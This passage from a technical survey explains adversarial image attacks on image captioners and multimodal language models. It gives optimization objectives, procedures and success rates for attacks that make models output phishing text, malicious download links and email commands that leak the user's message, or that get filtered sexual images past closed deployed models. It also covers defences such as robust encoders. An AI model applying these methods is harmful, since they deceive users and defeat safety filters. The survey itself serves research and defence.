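Show-and-Fool's images may have failed to transfer because the changes to them were small, since Chen and colleagues got good transfer only with much larger changes. Small changes cannot explain why the feature-matching images failed, because those made for Show-and-Tell had an RMS change about three times as large as in Chen and colleagues' strongest test on Show-Attend-and-Tell. Chen and colleagues more likely succeeded because their models shared a CNN, as Chaturvedi and Garain suggest.

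Knowing which CNN the victim uses may not be enough if its designers have fine-tuned that CNN. Chaturvedi and Garain used the fine-tuned weights for both captioners. They report that the attack succeeded less often with the original pretrained weights, but don't say by how much. For victims whose CNN isn't fine-tuned, such as N2NMN, they suggest making one altered image for each popular CNN, since there are few of them and one of the images should work.

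### Training a generator to match features

In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) trained a network to produce the perturbation, again assuming that the attacker knows the captioner's CNN but not its decoder. They describe their attack as the first on a captioner through its visual encoder alone, although Chaturvedi and Garain had released *Mimic and Fool* two years earlier.

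The attacker selects photographs of one class, such as dogs, and one target image from another class. A generator turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which the attacker scales and adds to a photograph. A pretrained CNN without its classification layer computes the features of the altered photograph and the target image. The attacker uses the gradient of the squared difference between these features to improve the altered photograph, and trains the generator to reproduce the improved perturbation. Because the input pattern is fixed, the trained generator apparently gives the same perturbation for every photograph in the class, whereas *Mimic and Fool* needs a new optimization for each image.

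At the largest perturbation size, Show-and-Tell gave the altered image exactly the same caption as the target image in 64.1% of cases, and Show-Attend-and-Tell did so in 66.7%. At the smallest size, the rates were 31.9% and 39.3%. Aafaq and colleagues also used the loose criterion from the DenseCap tests, a METEOR score above 0.15, which raised the rates at the largest size to 90.1% and 95.3%.

They compare their attack with the classifier shortcut and give their success rate on Show-and-Tell as 66.7%, but their own results list that figure for Show-Attend-and-Tell. The correct figure, 64.1%, is still well above the shortcut's 34.5%, and it counts only exact captions, while Chen and colleagues accepted a single related word. The two tests used different photographs and targets, so the gap is only approximate, but the higher rate supports matching features over changing labels.

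EM had done much worse on Show-and-Tell than on Show-Attend-and-Tell, and Yan Xu and colleagues thought the long path through Show-and-Tell's decoder had weakened it. Aafaq and colleagues attack the image features instead, and they point out that their gradient never passes through the decoder. Their similar rates on the two captioners are consistent with Yan Xu and colleagues' explanation.

Aafaq and colleagues also call their attack highly transferable. Their experiments support this only when the decoder changes, because the attacker always knows the CNN. They didn't test the images on a captioner with a different CNN, where Chaturvedi and Garain's feature matching had failed.

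## Which optimization methods carried over to multimodal language models?

An attacker who has the weights of a multimodal language model can compute gradients from its words back to the pixels, as earlier attackers did with Show-and-Tell. Since 2023, researchers have used this access to make open models write sentences the researchers chose. They kept the log-probability loss of Chen and colleagues almost unchanged, but replaced the norm penalty and the search for its weight *c* with a fixed limit on how much any pixel value can change.

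### A limit in place of a penalty

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source model with 9 billion parameters that connects CLIP's vision encoder to a language model. They considered a third party who publishes altered images to mislead honest users, for example by making the model caption a photograph "Please reset your password". To keep users from noticing the change, the attack kept every pixel value within 1 or 4 grey levels of the original.

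The table compares the old and new objectives. *Q* is the text prompt the user supplies with the image, and *S*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the target's words before position *t*.

| | Show-and-Fool | Schlarmann and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize | $c \cdot \mathrm{loss}(I+\delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$ | $-\sum_t \log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, Q, S_{<t})$ |
| Subject to | $I+\delta \in [-1,1]^n$ | $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$ |
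| How the attacker controls size | Search over *c* for each image | Choose *ε* once |
| Reported result | Success rate and average norm | Success rate at each *ε* |

The expression ‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any pixel value. The sum in the right-hand column is the log-probability loss with a prompt added, and teacher forcing supplies the earlier target words. (As printed, the objective takes those words from the true caption. This must be a slip, because the attack would then never train the model to continue the target sentence.)

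Projected gradient descent (PGD), the same step-and-clip procedure as I-FGSM, solves the new problem.

With a limit of 4 grey levels, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 96 and 104. If it has reached 103.5 and the next step adds 1, clipping lowers the result from 104.5 to 104.

The two formulations are closely related. If an image minimizes Show-and-Fool's objective for some *c* and its change has a Euclidean norm of 2, no change with a norm of 2 or less can give a lower text loss, because it would also lower the total objective. Each *c* therefore corresponds to some limit on the norm, but the attacker learns which one only after running the attack. Setting the limit directly removes the need to search for *c* and lets the attack minimize the text loss alone within that limit. This avoids the problem that Yan Xu and colleagues probably had when they fixed *c* at 1 for every image.

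The disadvantage of PGD is that it keeps changes within the limit but does not minimize them. When Schlarmann and Hein removed the smallest 40% of the pixel changes from images attacked with a limit of 4, the attack still worked well.

Schlarmann and Hein used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and found that a targeted attack needs many steps. On 100 photographs, with changes limited to one grey level, the attack succeeded 12% of the time after 100 steps, 56% after 500, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 5,000. Show-and-Fool also used up to 5,000 steps per image, spread over five values of *c*. It succeeded 95.8% of the time with an average RMS change of 0.54 grey levels, so the changes were similar in size. The tests differ in other ways, though. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in the output, which is more lenient than requiring an exact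 match, but they chose targets that have nothing to do with describing a photograph.

OpenFlamingo also accepts captioned example images before the one it has to describe. With four examples and 500 steps, the attack produced the output "Please reset your password" 53.2% of the time when it altered only the image to be described, and 86.0% of the time when it altered the examples too.

### The margin loss and the tanh variable

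Schlarmann and Hein used only the log-probability loss, and several later attacks also maximize the target's probability. Other attacks may still use the margin loss, but attackers have little need for it because Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in success between the two losses, and the code that trains a language model already includes the log-probability loss.

*Attention Hijacking* still uses the margin in its analysis. It treats an attack as successful if every target word has a positive margin, meaning that it scores higher than any other candidate word.

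The attack in that paper also uses a threshold like the one in the C&W loss, but applies it to the ratio of average attention on the image to average attention on the prompt. The penalty disappears once this ratio reaches 1.5. On prompts unrelated to the image, this version succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a version that keeps raising the ratio. A third version, which stops at a fixed difference between the two averages, reached only 73.0%, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the result.

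The tanh variable returned in a new form. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, presented VMA, an attack that writes each altered pixel value *x′* as

$$x' = \underline{x} + \sigma(z)\,(\overline{x} - \underline{x})$$

where $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lowest and highest values the limit allows, and *σ* is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimizer can change *z* freely. For a pixel value *x* that isn't close to black or white, the formula simplifies to

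$$x' = x + \epsilon \tanh(z/2)$$

This is the change of variables that Carlini and Wagner used, except that it keeps the value within *ε* of the original instead of only within the legal range. Wang and colleagues optimize the new variable with Adam, as Chen and colleagues did.

They adopted this method after PGD had failed to force exact outputs on LLaVA, an open model that also uses CLIP's encoder. But PGD can work on LLaVA models, and *Attention Hijacking* found no method consistently better in its comparison. The table gives exact-match success rates with a limit of 16 grey levels, averaged over five target replies, for the question the attacker used during optimization. The images come from the VLGuard and VQAv2 collections.

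| Model | VLGuard: PGD | VMA | VQAv2: PGD | VMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.8% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 85.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

VMA was clearly better than PGD on LLaVA-1.5, but on InternVL-2.5 it did less than half as well with the VQAv2 images. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 90.25% over four models and five prompts, as judged by GPT-4o, but their individual figures average 90.75%. Two of the models also have identical rates for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

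Step size may matter more than the change of variables. In *Attention Hijacking*, the loss of attacks with a fixed step size began to oscillate after 100 to 200 steps, so an image alternated between working and failing. Dividing the step size by 10 after every 100 steps raised the success rate of the paper's new attack from 90.0% to 100% on the original question, and from 74.7% to 99.6% on unrelated ones. VMA's optimizer, Adam, also adapts its step size.

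### Keywords and free words

Attackers can easily use teacher forcing to control only the opening words of a reply, because no unknown words come before them. They use this to make a model start complying with a request it would otherwise refuse, and the model often keeps complying on its own.

Controlling a later word is harder because the attacker doesn't know what the model will have written by then. This problem arises in *Attention Hijacking*, which tries to keep the model from ending its reply in order to waste the operator's computing time. The attacker feeds the decoder a fixed 128-token text, made by repeating two sentences about describing an image, and lowers the probability of the stop token at every position. The attacker then removes the text and lets the model write its own reply. With pixel changes limited to 8 grey levels, InternVL-2.5's replies to new questions averaged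 more than 6,000 tokens.

An attack can also generate the model's current reply repeatedly and optimize on that, as Chen and colleagues did in their keyword attack. Using a fixed text takes less compute, and it worked here even though the model would not have written that text itself.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes an image that makes LLaVA write an email command containing the user's own message. The target text is fixed except for a gap in the middle, where the message goes. The attacker cannot know a future user's message, but knows every message in the training examples and can write out the complete target for each one. Unlike EM, the method therefore doesn't need to sum over free words. Making the model copy the message into the gap is harder than forcing a fixed sentence. With pixel changes limited to 16 grey levels, the success rates were 90% for the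 command and 99% for a fixed sentence. With a limit of 8, they were 73% and 99%.

Attackers also still try to make a model mention a chosen object in its own words. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) tests this on Qwen3-VL with changes of at most 4 grey levels. The attacker chooses a target image instead of a keyword and resizes it so that its image vectors line up with those of the photograph under attack. The test includes asking the model to name the main object, and a separate language model judges the replies. The goal is similar to that of the keyword attack, but the attacker no longer has to find a position in the sentence for the word.

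### Inherited or reinvented?

Schlarmann and Hein cite Show-and-Fool and Attend and Attack as earlier attacks on CNN-RNN systems. They don't cite the VQA attack by Xiaojun Xu and colleagues or the partial-caption attack by Yan Xu and colleagues. Bailey and colleagues and *Attention Hijacking* cite none of these four attacks.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cites most of the older work, including both Xu papers, but says the older methods are difficult to adapt to current models because they were designed for small CNN-RNN systems. Yet its simplest attack minimizes the language model's loss on the target text, which is the log-probability loss that Chen and colleagues had used, so at least this part of the older method needed little adaptation.

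This loss is easy to reinvent because it is the usual training loss of a language model, and PGD was already standard for attacking classifiers. Researchers who don't cite earlier work may have arrived at the method independently, though a missing citation doesn't prove it. The tanh variable looks like a clearer case of reinvention, because Wang and colleagues don't cite Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also describe their work as the first to control each word of such a model's output with an imperceptible change, although Schlarmann and Hein had forced exact sentences two years earlier.

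### One image for many questions

The VQA attack of Xiaojun Xu and colleagues needs a separate run for each question. This is a greater disadvantage against a multimodal language model, because users can type anything. In *Attention Hijacking*, an image made with PGD for one question made InternVL-2.5 give the target reply 92.8% of the time when the model was asked that question, 34.1% when the question was rephrased and 3.5% when it was asked an unrelated question.

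The obvious remedy is to optimize one image over many prompts at once:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(I+\delta, Q_i, S)$$

Here *Q<sub>i</sub>* is one of *k* prompts and *L* is the log-probability loss for the target *S*. Luo and colleagues found that using more prompts raises the success rate on unseen prompts, but that the benefit soon levels off. On OpenFlamingo, with the target "unknown" and a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels, the success rate rose from 22% with one prompt to 62% with ten, but little further with 100.

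Their own attack, CroPA, also alters the prompts during optimization:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{\delta_Q}\; \mathcal{L}(I+\delta, Q+\delta_Q, S)$$

The change *δ<sub>Q</sub>* applies to the vectors that represent the prompt's words. The algorithm picks a prompt and changes the image to make the target more probable. At set intervals, it also changes the prompt's vectors to make the target less probable. For example, a change to the prompt might lower the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.4, and the next changes to the image have to raise it again. The attacker discards the altered prompts at the end, since real users will type ordinary ones.

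CroPA reached 74% with ten prompts. The altered vectors were still closer to their original words than to any others, so they covered variations that no ordinary prompt could. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproducibility study, confirmed that the benefit of adding prompts levels off quickly and that the simpler attacks don't match CroPA even with more prompts.

Bailey and colleagues nevertheless got excellent results by simply summing the loss over prompts. They optimized an image over 52,000 general instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. The target output was a message directing the user to download a guide from a malicious website, and an attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched it exactly.

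| Limit, in grey levels | Success on unseen instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 16 | 99% |
| 32 | 100% |

Each rate comes from testing one altered image on many instructions, so it is little evidence of how well the attack works on other photographs. Bailey and colleagues rounded the pixel values to whole grey levels before the test, so these images would survive being saved as ordinary files. Their result is compatible with that of Luo and colleagues, who used at most 100 prompts and attacked other models. Bailey and colleagues used 52,000 prompts and optimized each image for up to 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

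The attention term in *Attention Hijacking*, which requires the model to attend to the image, achieves a similar effect with three questions per image. On InternVL-2.5, the attack succeeded on 97.1% of rephrased questions and 95.7% of unrelated ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 79.0% and 66.2%. In a separate test on InternVL-2.5, the attention term mattered far more than the extra questions. Removing it lowered success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%, while using a single question lowered it only to 96.0%.

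### Does the question still put some answers out of reach?

Xiaojun Xu and colleagues could not make MCB answer "partly" to a question about an animal. The multimodal language models attacked since then have not shown such a firm limit. *Attention Hijacking* targeted lists of 20 to 100 random words, beginning "apple chair river happy walk". When the user asked the same question used to optimize the attack, InternVL-2.5 reproduced the exact list more than 90% of the time for lists of up to 60 words. If each word succeeded or failed independently, a 60-word list would require a success rate above 99.8% per word. The attack succeeded less often with longer lists, especially when the user asked an unrelated question.

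Bailey and colleagues got a similar result with LLaVA. They placed random dictionary words, such as "hexapartite" and "jockeyism", before and after the user's message. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average across five photographs.

These models tend to produce fluent text when the attacker does not specify the output. Schlarmann and Hein ran an untargeted attack with a perturbation limit of one grey level and published eight captions without selecting the best. The captions were wrong but grammatical, such as "A pug in an onion". With a limit of four grey levels, one caption only repeated "spider web". The random-word results show that a targeted attack can overcome this tendency.

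Attention may explain why, because it determines how much the image and the prompt each contribute to the next word. *Attention Hijacking* derives an approximate lower bound on a target word's margin *Δ<sub>t</sub>*:

$$\Delta_t \;\geq\; \alpha_t A_{\text{image}} - \gamma_t A_{\text{text}} - \beta_t$$

*A*<sub>image</sub> and *A*<sub>text</sub> are the total attention on the image and on the prompt. The other terms measure how strongly the image supports the target, how strongly a new prompt can work against it, and the remaining error. In an invented example, *α<sub>t</sub>* and *γ<sub>t</sub>* are 20 and *β<sub>t</sub>* is 2. With attention of 0.3 on the image and 0.5 on the prompt, the bound is −6 and guarantees nothing. With 0.6 on the image and 0.2 on the prompt, the bound is 6, so the target word scores higher than every other word.

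In the toy model of "sheep" and "partly", the question's contribution to each score was fixed, and the image had to outweigh it. Here the altered image can also reduce the question's influence. The derivation assumes that the margin changes linearly near the image, and nobody knows the constants in advance, so it explains the results but does not prove that any target can be forced.

How well a target fits the prompt may still affect how hard it is to force. Luo and colleagues tried six short targets on OpenFlamingo with CroPA:

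| Target | Questions about the image | Requests for a caption | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "metaphor" | 99% | 62% | 87% |
| "I am sorry" | 96% | 72% | 83% |
| "unknown" | 98% | 34% | 74% |
| "very good" | 97% | 27% | 71% |
| "too late" | 95% | 20% | 70% |
| "not sure" | 86% | 17% | 55% |

They conclude that neither meaning nor length is likely to explain the differences, since "metaphor" is an odd answer and "not sure" a natural one. Six targets of one to three words are too few to settle this. The table also shows that every target worked better on questions than on caption requests. A short phrase is a normal answer to a question but an unusual caption, so the model's usual outputs for each task may still make some targets harder to produce. "All prompts" also includes general questions and classification prompts.

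Length has a clearer effect, with longer targets succeeding less often. Schlarmann and Hein compared "Please reset your password" with a false claim about vaccination that is twice as long. With perturbations limited to one grey level and 500 steps, the attack succeeded 51.7% of the time for the password message and 4.0% for the vaccination claim. With a limit of four grey levels, the rates were 100% and 83.8%. The two targets also differ in content, but success also fell as the random-word lists got longer.

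Making a model consistently treat a false claim as true was much harder. Bailey and colleagues wanted LLaVA to answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. This attack has no single target sentence, because the answer that fits the false claim depends on the question. They first gave the model a written instruction to believe the claim and recorded its probabilities for every next word. Then they optimized an image to make the model produce the same probabilities without the instruction.

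On 20 test questions, the image succeeded 10% of the time with a limit of 16 grey levels, 40% with 32 and 85% with no limit. The written instruction succeeded every time. Here the model has to combine the question with the false claim, whereas an image that forces a fixed sentence can make the model ignore the question. Some images did produce consistent answers, including one that placed the tower beside the Tiber.

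### Training the vision encoder to resist

Ordinary image processing gives limited protection. *Attention Hijacking* reports a success rate of 75.2% on unrelated questions, averaged over the unprocessed image and versions altered by noise, JPEG compression, rotation and cropping. Without the unprocessed image, the average is 69.1%. The attack had not been optimized to survive any of these changes.

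A stronger defence is to make the vision encoder less sensitive to small changes, since every altered image passes through it. An attacker can also target the encoder alone. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a white-box attack that aligns an image's encoder features with a target, for example to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP's original encoder without further training. Schlarmann and other colleagues therefore fine-tuned that encoder in *Robust CLIP* (2024). An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify adversarial images correctly. As *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains, this tends to overfit to the training task. The new method, FARE, needs no labels:

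$$\min_{f}\; \sum_{I}\; \max_{\lVert I'-I \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \lVert f(I') - f_{\text{original}}(I) \rVert_2^2$$

The inner step looks for the small change that moves the features *f*(*I′*) furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image. The outer step trains the encoder to keep the two sets of features close. This uses feature matching as a defence, with the clean image as the guide. Because the features of clean images also stay close to the original ones, a defender can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

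In an example from *Robust CLIP*, a targeted attack on LLaVA failed after the model's image encoder was replaced with one trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4 grey levels, and LLaVA still described the image well. This protection lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did in the comparison by Cui and colleagues.

A later test found that the protection weakens against larger changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports targeted success rates close to 100% on LLaVA with the original encoder. FARE, again trained with a limit of 4 grey levels, gave partial protection against smaller changes, but most attacks succeeded with a limit of 8. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because 8 is twice the limit FARE was trained to resist. But attackers don't have to stay within that training limit, and 8 grey levels is still a common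 limit in research.

The same paper introduces two encoders, one of which combines feature alignment with adversarial training. Both suppressed the targeted attacks and kept captions accurate, but defences often look strongest in their designers' own tests. Bailey and colleagues had good reason to expect slow progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best accuracy under attack with a limit of 8 rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

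## How are closed multimodal models attacked without their weights?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main multimodal language models, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from public models or on the closed model's answers.

Most transfer attacks use feature matching. Against captioners and VQA systems, this worked only when the surrogate and the victim had the same CNN. Many open multimodal models now share an encoder. LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo use OpenAI's CLIP, according to *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), while BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use a related encoder, EVA-CLIP.

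*Robust CLIP* shows the effect of this sharing. Images altered to damage OpenFlamingo's captions also damaged LLaVA's, and vice versa, even though the two have different language models and connectors. The altered images stopped working when the target model used an encoder trained to resist small image changes. A closed model's encoder is secret, so an attack's success depends on how closely that encoder resembles the public ones.

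### Matching the embedding of a target

CLIP consists of an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, called embeddings. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used such encoders as surrogates and compared two objectives. Their attack is known as AttackVLM. The first objective matches the altered image to a target sentence *S*, and the second matches it to a target picture *I<sub>g</sub>*:

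$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} f(I+\delta)^{\top} g(S) \qquad\qquad \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} f(I+\delta)^{\top} f(I_g)$$

They made the target picture by giving the sentence to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. PGD solves both problems.

If the embeddings have length 1, the second objective is equivalent to the squared distance in *Mimic and Fool*, because ‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 − 2*a*·*b*. The guarantee is weaker than in *Mimic and Fool*, which matched everything the decoder received. CLIP's embedding is one vector for the whole image, but a multimodal language model commonly receives one for each patch, so two images with the same CLIP embedding can still give the language model different inputs.

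Zhao and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs by at most 8 grey levels, using random MSCOCO captions as targets. They asked each victim "what is the content of this image?" and measured the similarity between its reply and the target sentence with five CLIP text encoders. These are the averages:

| Victim | Unaltered photograph | Matched to the sentence | Matched to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
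| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

An unrelated reply already scores about 0.4, so the attack had almost no effect on Img2Prompt or LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues describe the success rate of transfer as high, which fits only BLIP and UniDiffuser. (BLIP and BLIP-2 also have identical scores for sentence matching with all five text encoders, which may be a copying error.)

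Matching a picture worked better on every victim, even though matching the sentence looked far more successful on the surrogate. On one version of CLIP, sentence matching raised the image's similarity to the target sentence to 0.570. Picture matching reached only 0.302, close to the 0.313 scored by the picture Stable Diffusion had drawn to illustrate the sentence. Sentence matching probably scored so much higher than a real illustration by exploiting quirks of that encoder, which other encoders don't share.

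*Chain of Attack* (2024) reports that larger open models resisted transferred attacks better than smaller ones, and that it was much easier to cause an unrelated reply than the target reply. Results on closed models soon showed that size alone gives little protection.

### Cropping the image and combining surrogates

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried earlier attacks on closed models and found that most failed. AttackVLM succeeded on at most 2% of images with GPT-4o, even when pixels could change by up to 16 grey levels. The attacked models often detected something odd and described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". When AttackVLM failed on Gemini 2.0, 45% of the replies were vague in this way.

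Their own attack, M-Attack, makes two changes. At each step it cuts a random region out of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and matches that region to the target picture. It also averages the similarity over *m* surrogates:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\bigl(f_j(T(I+\delta)),\; f_j(I_g)\bigr)$$

Here *T* is the random crop and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Cropping the target picture too makes little difference.

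Cropping forces many overlapping parts of the image to each resemble the target, so the noise can't depend on one pattern spread over the whole picture. Li and colleagues found that matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, so surrogate similarity was again a poor guide to transfer.

An ensemble of surrogates helps for a related reason. Each surrogate's gradient has a part that other encoders share and a part specific to that surrogate. Averaging the gradients of *m* surrogates keeps the shared part and, if the specific parts are unrelated, shrinks them by a factor of √*m*. For example, if the specific part is twice as large as the shared part with one surrogate, the two are the same size with four. More of each step then goes in a direction that should also work on an unknown encoder.

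Li and colleagues add that encoders with small patches contribute fine detail, and encoders with large patches preserve the overall structure. Removing the ensemble lowered M-Attack's scores by about 40%.

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which builds on M-Attack but aligns features differently. It raised the success rate on each of five closed models by 6.5 to 12.6 percentage points, though the rate stayed below 40% on two of them.

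*AnyAttack* (2024) trains a generator, as Aafaq and colleagues had done for captioners, so that it doesn't need a separate optimization for each image. CLIP turns the target picture into an embedding, and the generator turns the embedding into noise that can be added to any photograph. The generator learned from the LAION-400M collection without labels, because each image served as its own target. In Li and colleagues' tests, AnyAttack succeeded on 42% of images with GPT-4o, 48% with Gemini 2.0 and 23% with Claude 3.5, but it left a repetitive pattern that is easy to notice. *VisInject* (2026) points out that AnyAttack lets the attacker choose a target picture but can't encode a particular phrase. The same is true of M-Attack.

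### What a 95% success rate means now

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 images, with pixel changes limited to 16 grey levels. The victim model described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. The researchers also labelled each target picture with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and used GPT-4o to check how many of them the victim's description of the altered image covered. They reviewed a fifth of these checks by hand.

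| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of the keywords | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

In at least 13 of the 95 successes on GPT-4o, the description contained less than a quarter of the keywords. The threshold is still informative, because images from AttackVLM almost never passed it, but passing it shows only that the description moved noticeably towards the target.

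Chen and colleagues' 95.8% on Show-and-Tell isn't directly comparable to M-Attack's results. They had the captioner's weights, required the target sentence word for word, and changed the image by about 0.54 grey levels RMS, while M-Attack's changes average about 9. The nearest older equivalent to the last column is their three-keyword attack, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when every keyword had to appear. This comparison is also rough, because their keywords came from the captioner's own sentences, while people chose the keywords for M-Attack. GPT-4o might also leave out some keywords when it describes the real target picture, which would limit M-Attack's success rate, but the main results don't report how often this happens.

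Exact match would make little sense for these attacks, because the attacker specifies a picture and current models describe it in their own words, often at length. The older studies also used looser measures when exact wording was too hard to achieve, such as the METEOR threshold for DenseCap.

A similarity rate depends on the judge and the threshold, so even recent papers are hard to compare. FOA-Attack averaged a 68.4% success rate and a similarity of 0.41 across five closed models. A newer attack, described below, had nearly the same success rate on five other models, 66.7%, but a higher average similarity, 0.54. Either the newer test used a stricter threshold, or more of its replies matched the target fully or not at all.

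The metric can also favour the attack. A search that optimizes a CLIP text score will look better than one that optimizes something else when both are evaluated with a CLIP text score. Word-based scores such as BLEU provide a partial check.

### Newer closed models

M-Attack had little success with Claude in early 2025. With a limit of 8 grey levels, it reached only 5% on Claude 3.5, compared with 82% on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports much higher success rates on later Claude models, with 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Its attack also aligns features from intermediate layers of the surrogates. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that earlier attacks overfitted to their surrogates because they matched only the final layer.

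The model o1 reasons before answering, but it was about as easy to mislead as GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text and share vision components with their non-reasoning versions.

The newest closed models in a published test appear to be GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested each model on the same 1,000 pairs of source and target images. The paper's attack averaged 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. The gain was largest on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 25.0% to 55.7%, and smallest on Claude Opus 5, at 7.3 points.

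Successful attacks can differ widely in how much they change a model's description of an image. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three closed models described an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants and their natural surroundings. Descriptions of an altered photograph of a bird only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

These papers all introduce new attacks, and researchers have an interest in reporting high success rates for their own methods. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an old method instead, plain PGD on several public CLIP models, to attack six deployed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get a model to mistake one person for another or accept sexual images that it should filter out,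 and succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. They consider these rates a lower bound, since a real attacker could test several versions of an image and publish the one that works.

They also describe the most that any attack of this kind could achieve. An attacker who could secretly swap the image for any other before the model receives it could make the model identify person A as person B. But no substitute picture would make a model with access to the news answer the question "who died today?" with the name of someone who is alive. Embedding matching only approximates such a swap, so it can't do more. It affects the model's reply only by controlling what the model takes the picture to show.

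### Searching with the victim's answers alone

If the attacker can query the victim many times, its answers can take the place of a gradient. Let *s*(*I*) be the similarity between the target sentence and the victim's reply to image *I*. Zhao and colleagues added *N* small random patterns *δ<sub>n</sub>* to the image, scaled by *σ*, and estimated the gradient from the changes in the reply:

$$\nabla s(I) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl[s(I+\sigma\delta_n) - s(I)\bigr]\,\delta_n$$

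Suppose the similarity is 0.40, and one pattern raises it to 0.43 while another lowers it to 0.38. The estimate then moves the image towards the first pattern and away from the second. A pattern that leaves the reply unchanged adds nothing to the estimate.

The attack started from images already matched to the target picture, used 100 queries for each estimate, and kept the total change within 8 grey levels. The queries raised the score from 0.476 to 0.791 on Img2Prompt and from 0.400 to 0.542 on LLaVA, the two models that transfer alone had barely affected.

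In *Ask, Attend, Attack* (NeurIPS 2024), Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced an attack that uses no gradients. The only information it takes from the victim model is the output text. They tested it on Show-Attend-and-Tell and on ViT-GPT2, a captioner built from two transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

The attack has three stages. In the first, "Ask", the attacker picks a theme, such as photography, and makes many slightly altered copies of the image. The attacker then collects words related to the theme from the victim model's captions for these copies and uses them to write the target sentence. The second stage, "Attend", uses an ordinary image classifier to estimate which regions of the image matter for that sentence, and allows larger changes there.

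"Attack" is a search by differential evolution. It keeps a population of altered images *x<sub>j</sub>* and proposes a new version of each one:

$$v_j = x_j + F\,(x_{r1} - x_{r2}) + F\,(x_{\text{best}} - x_j)$$

The images *x*<sub>*r*1</sub> and *x*<sub>*r*2</sub> are two random members of the population, *x*<sub>best</sub> is the member whose caption is closest to the target, and *F* sets the step size. If a pixel has the value 100 in the current image, 104 in the best image, and 101 and 98 in the two random ones, then with *F* = 0.5 its new value is 100 + 1.5 + 2 = 103.5. The algorithm then mixes new and old pixel values at random and keeps the result only if the victim's caption for it is at least as close to the target as the caption for the current image.

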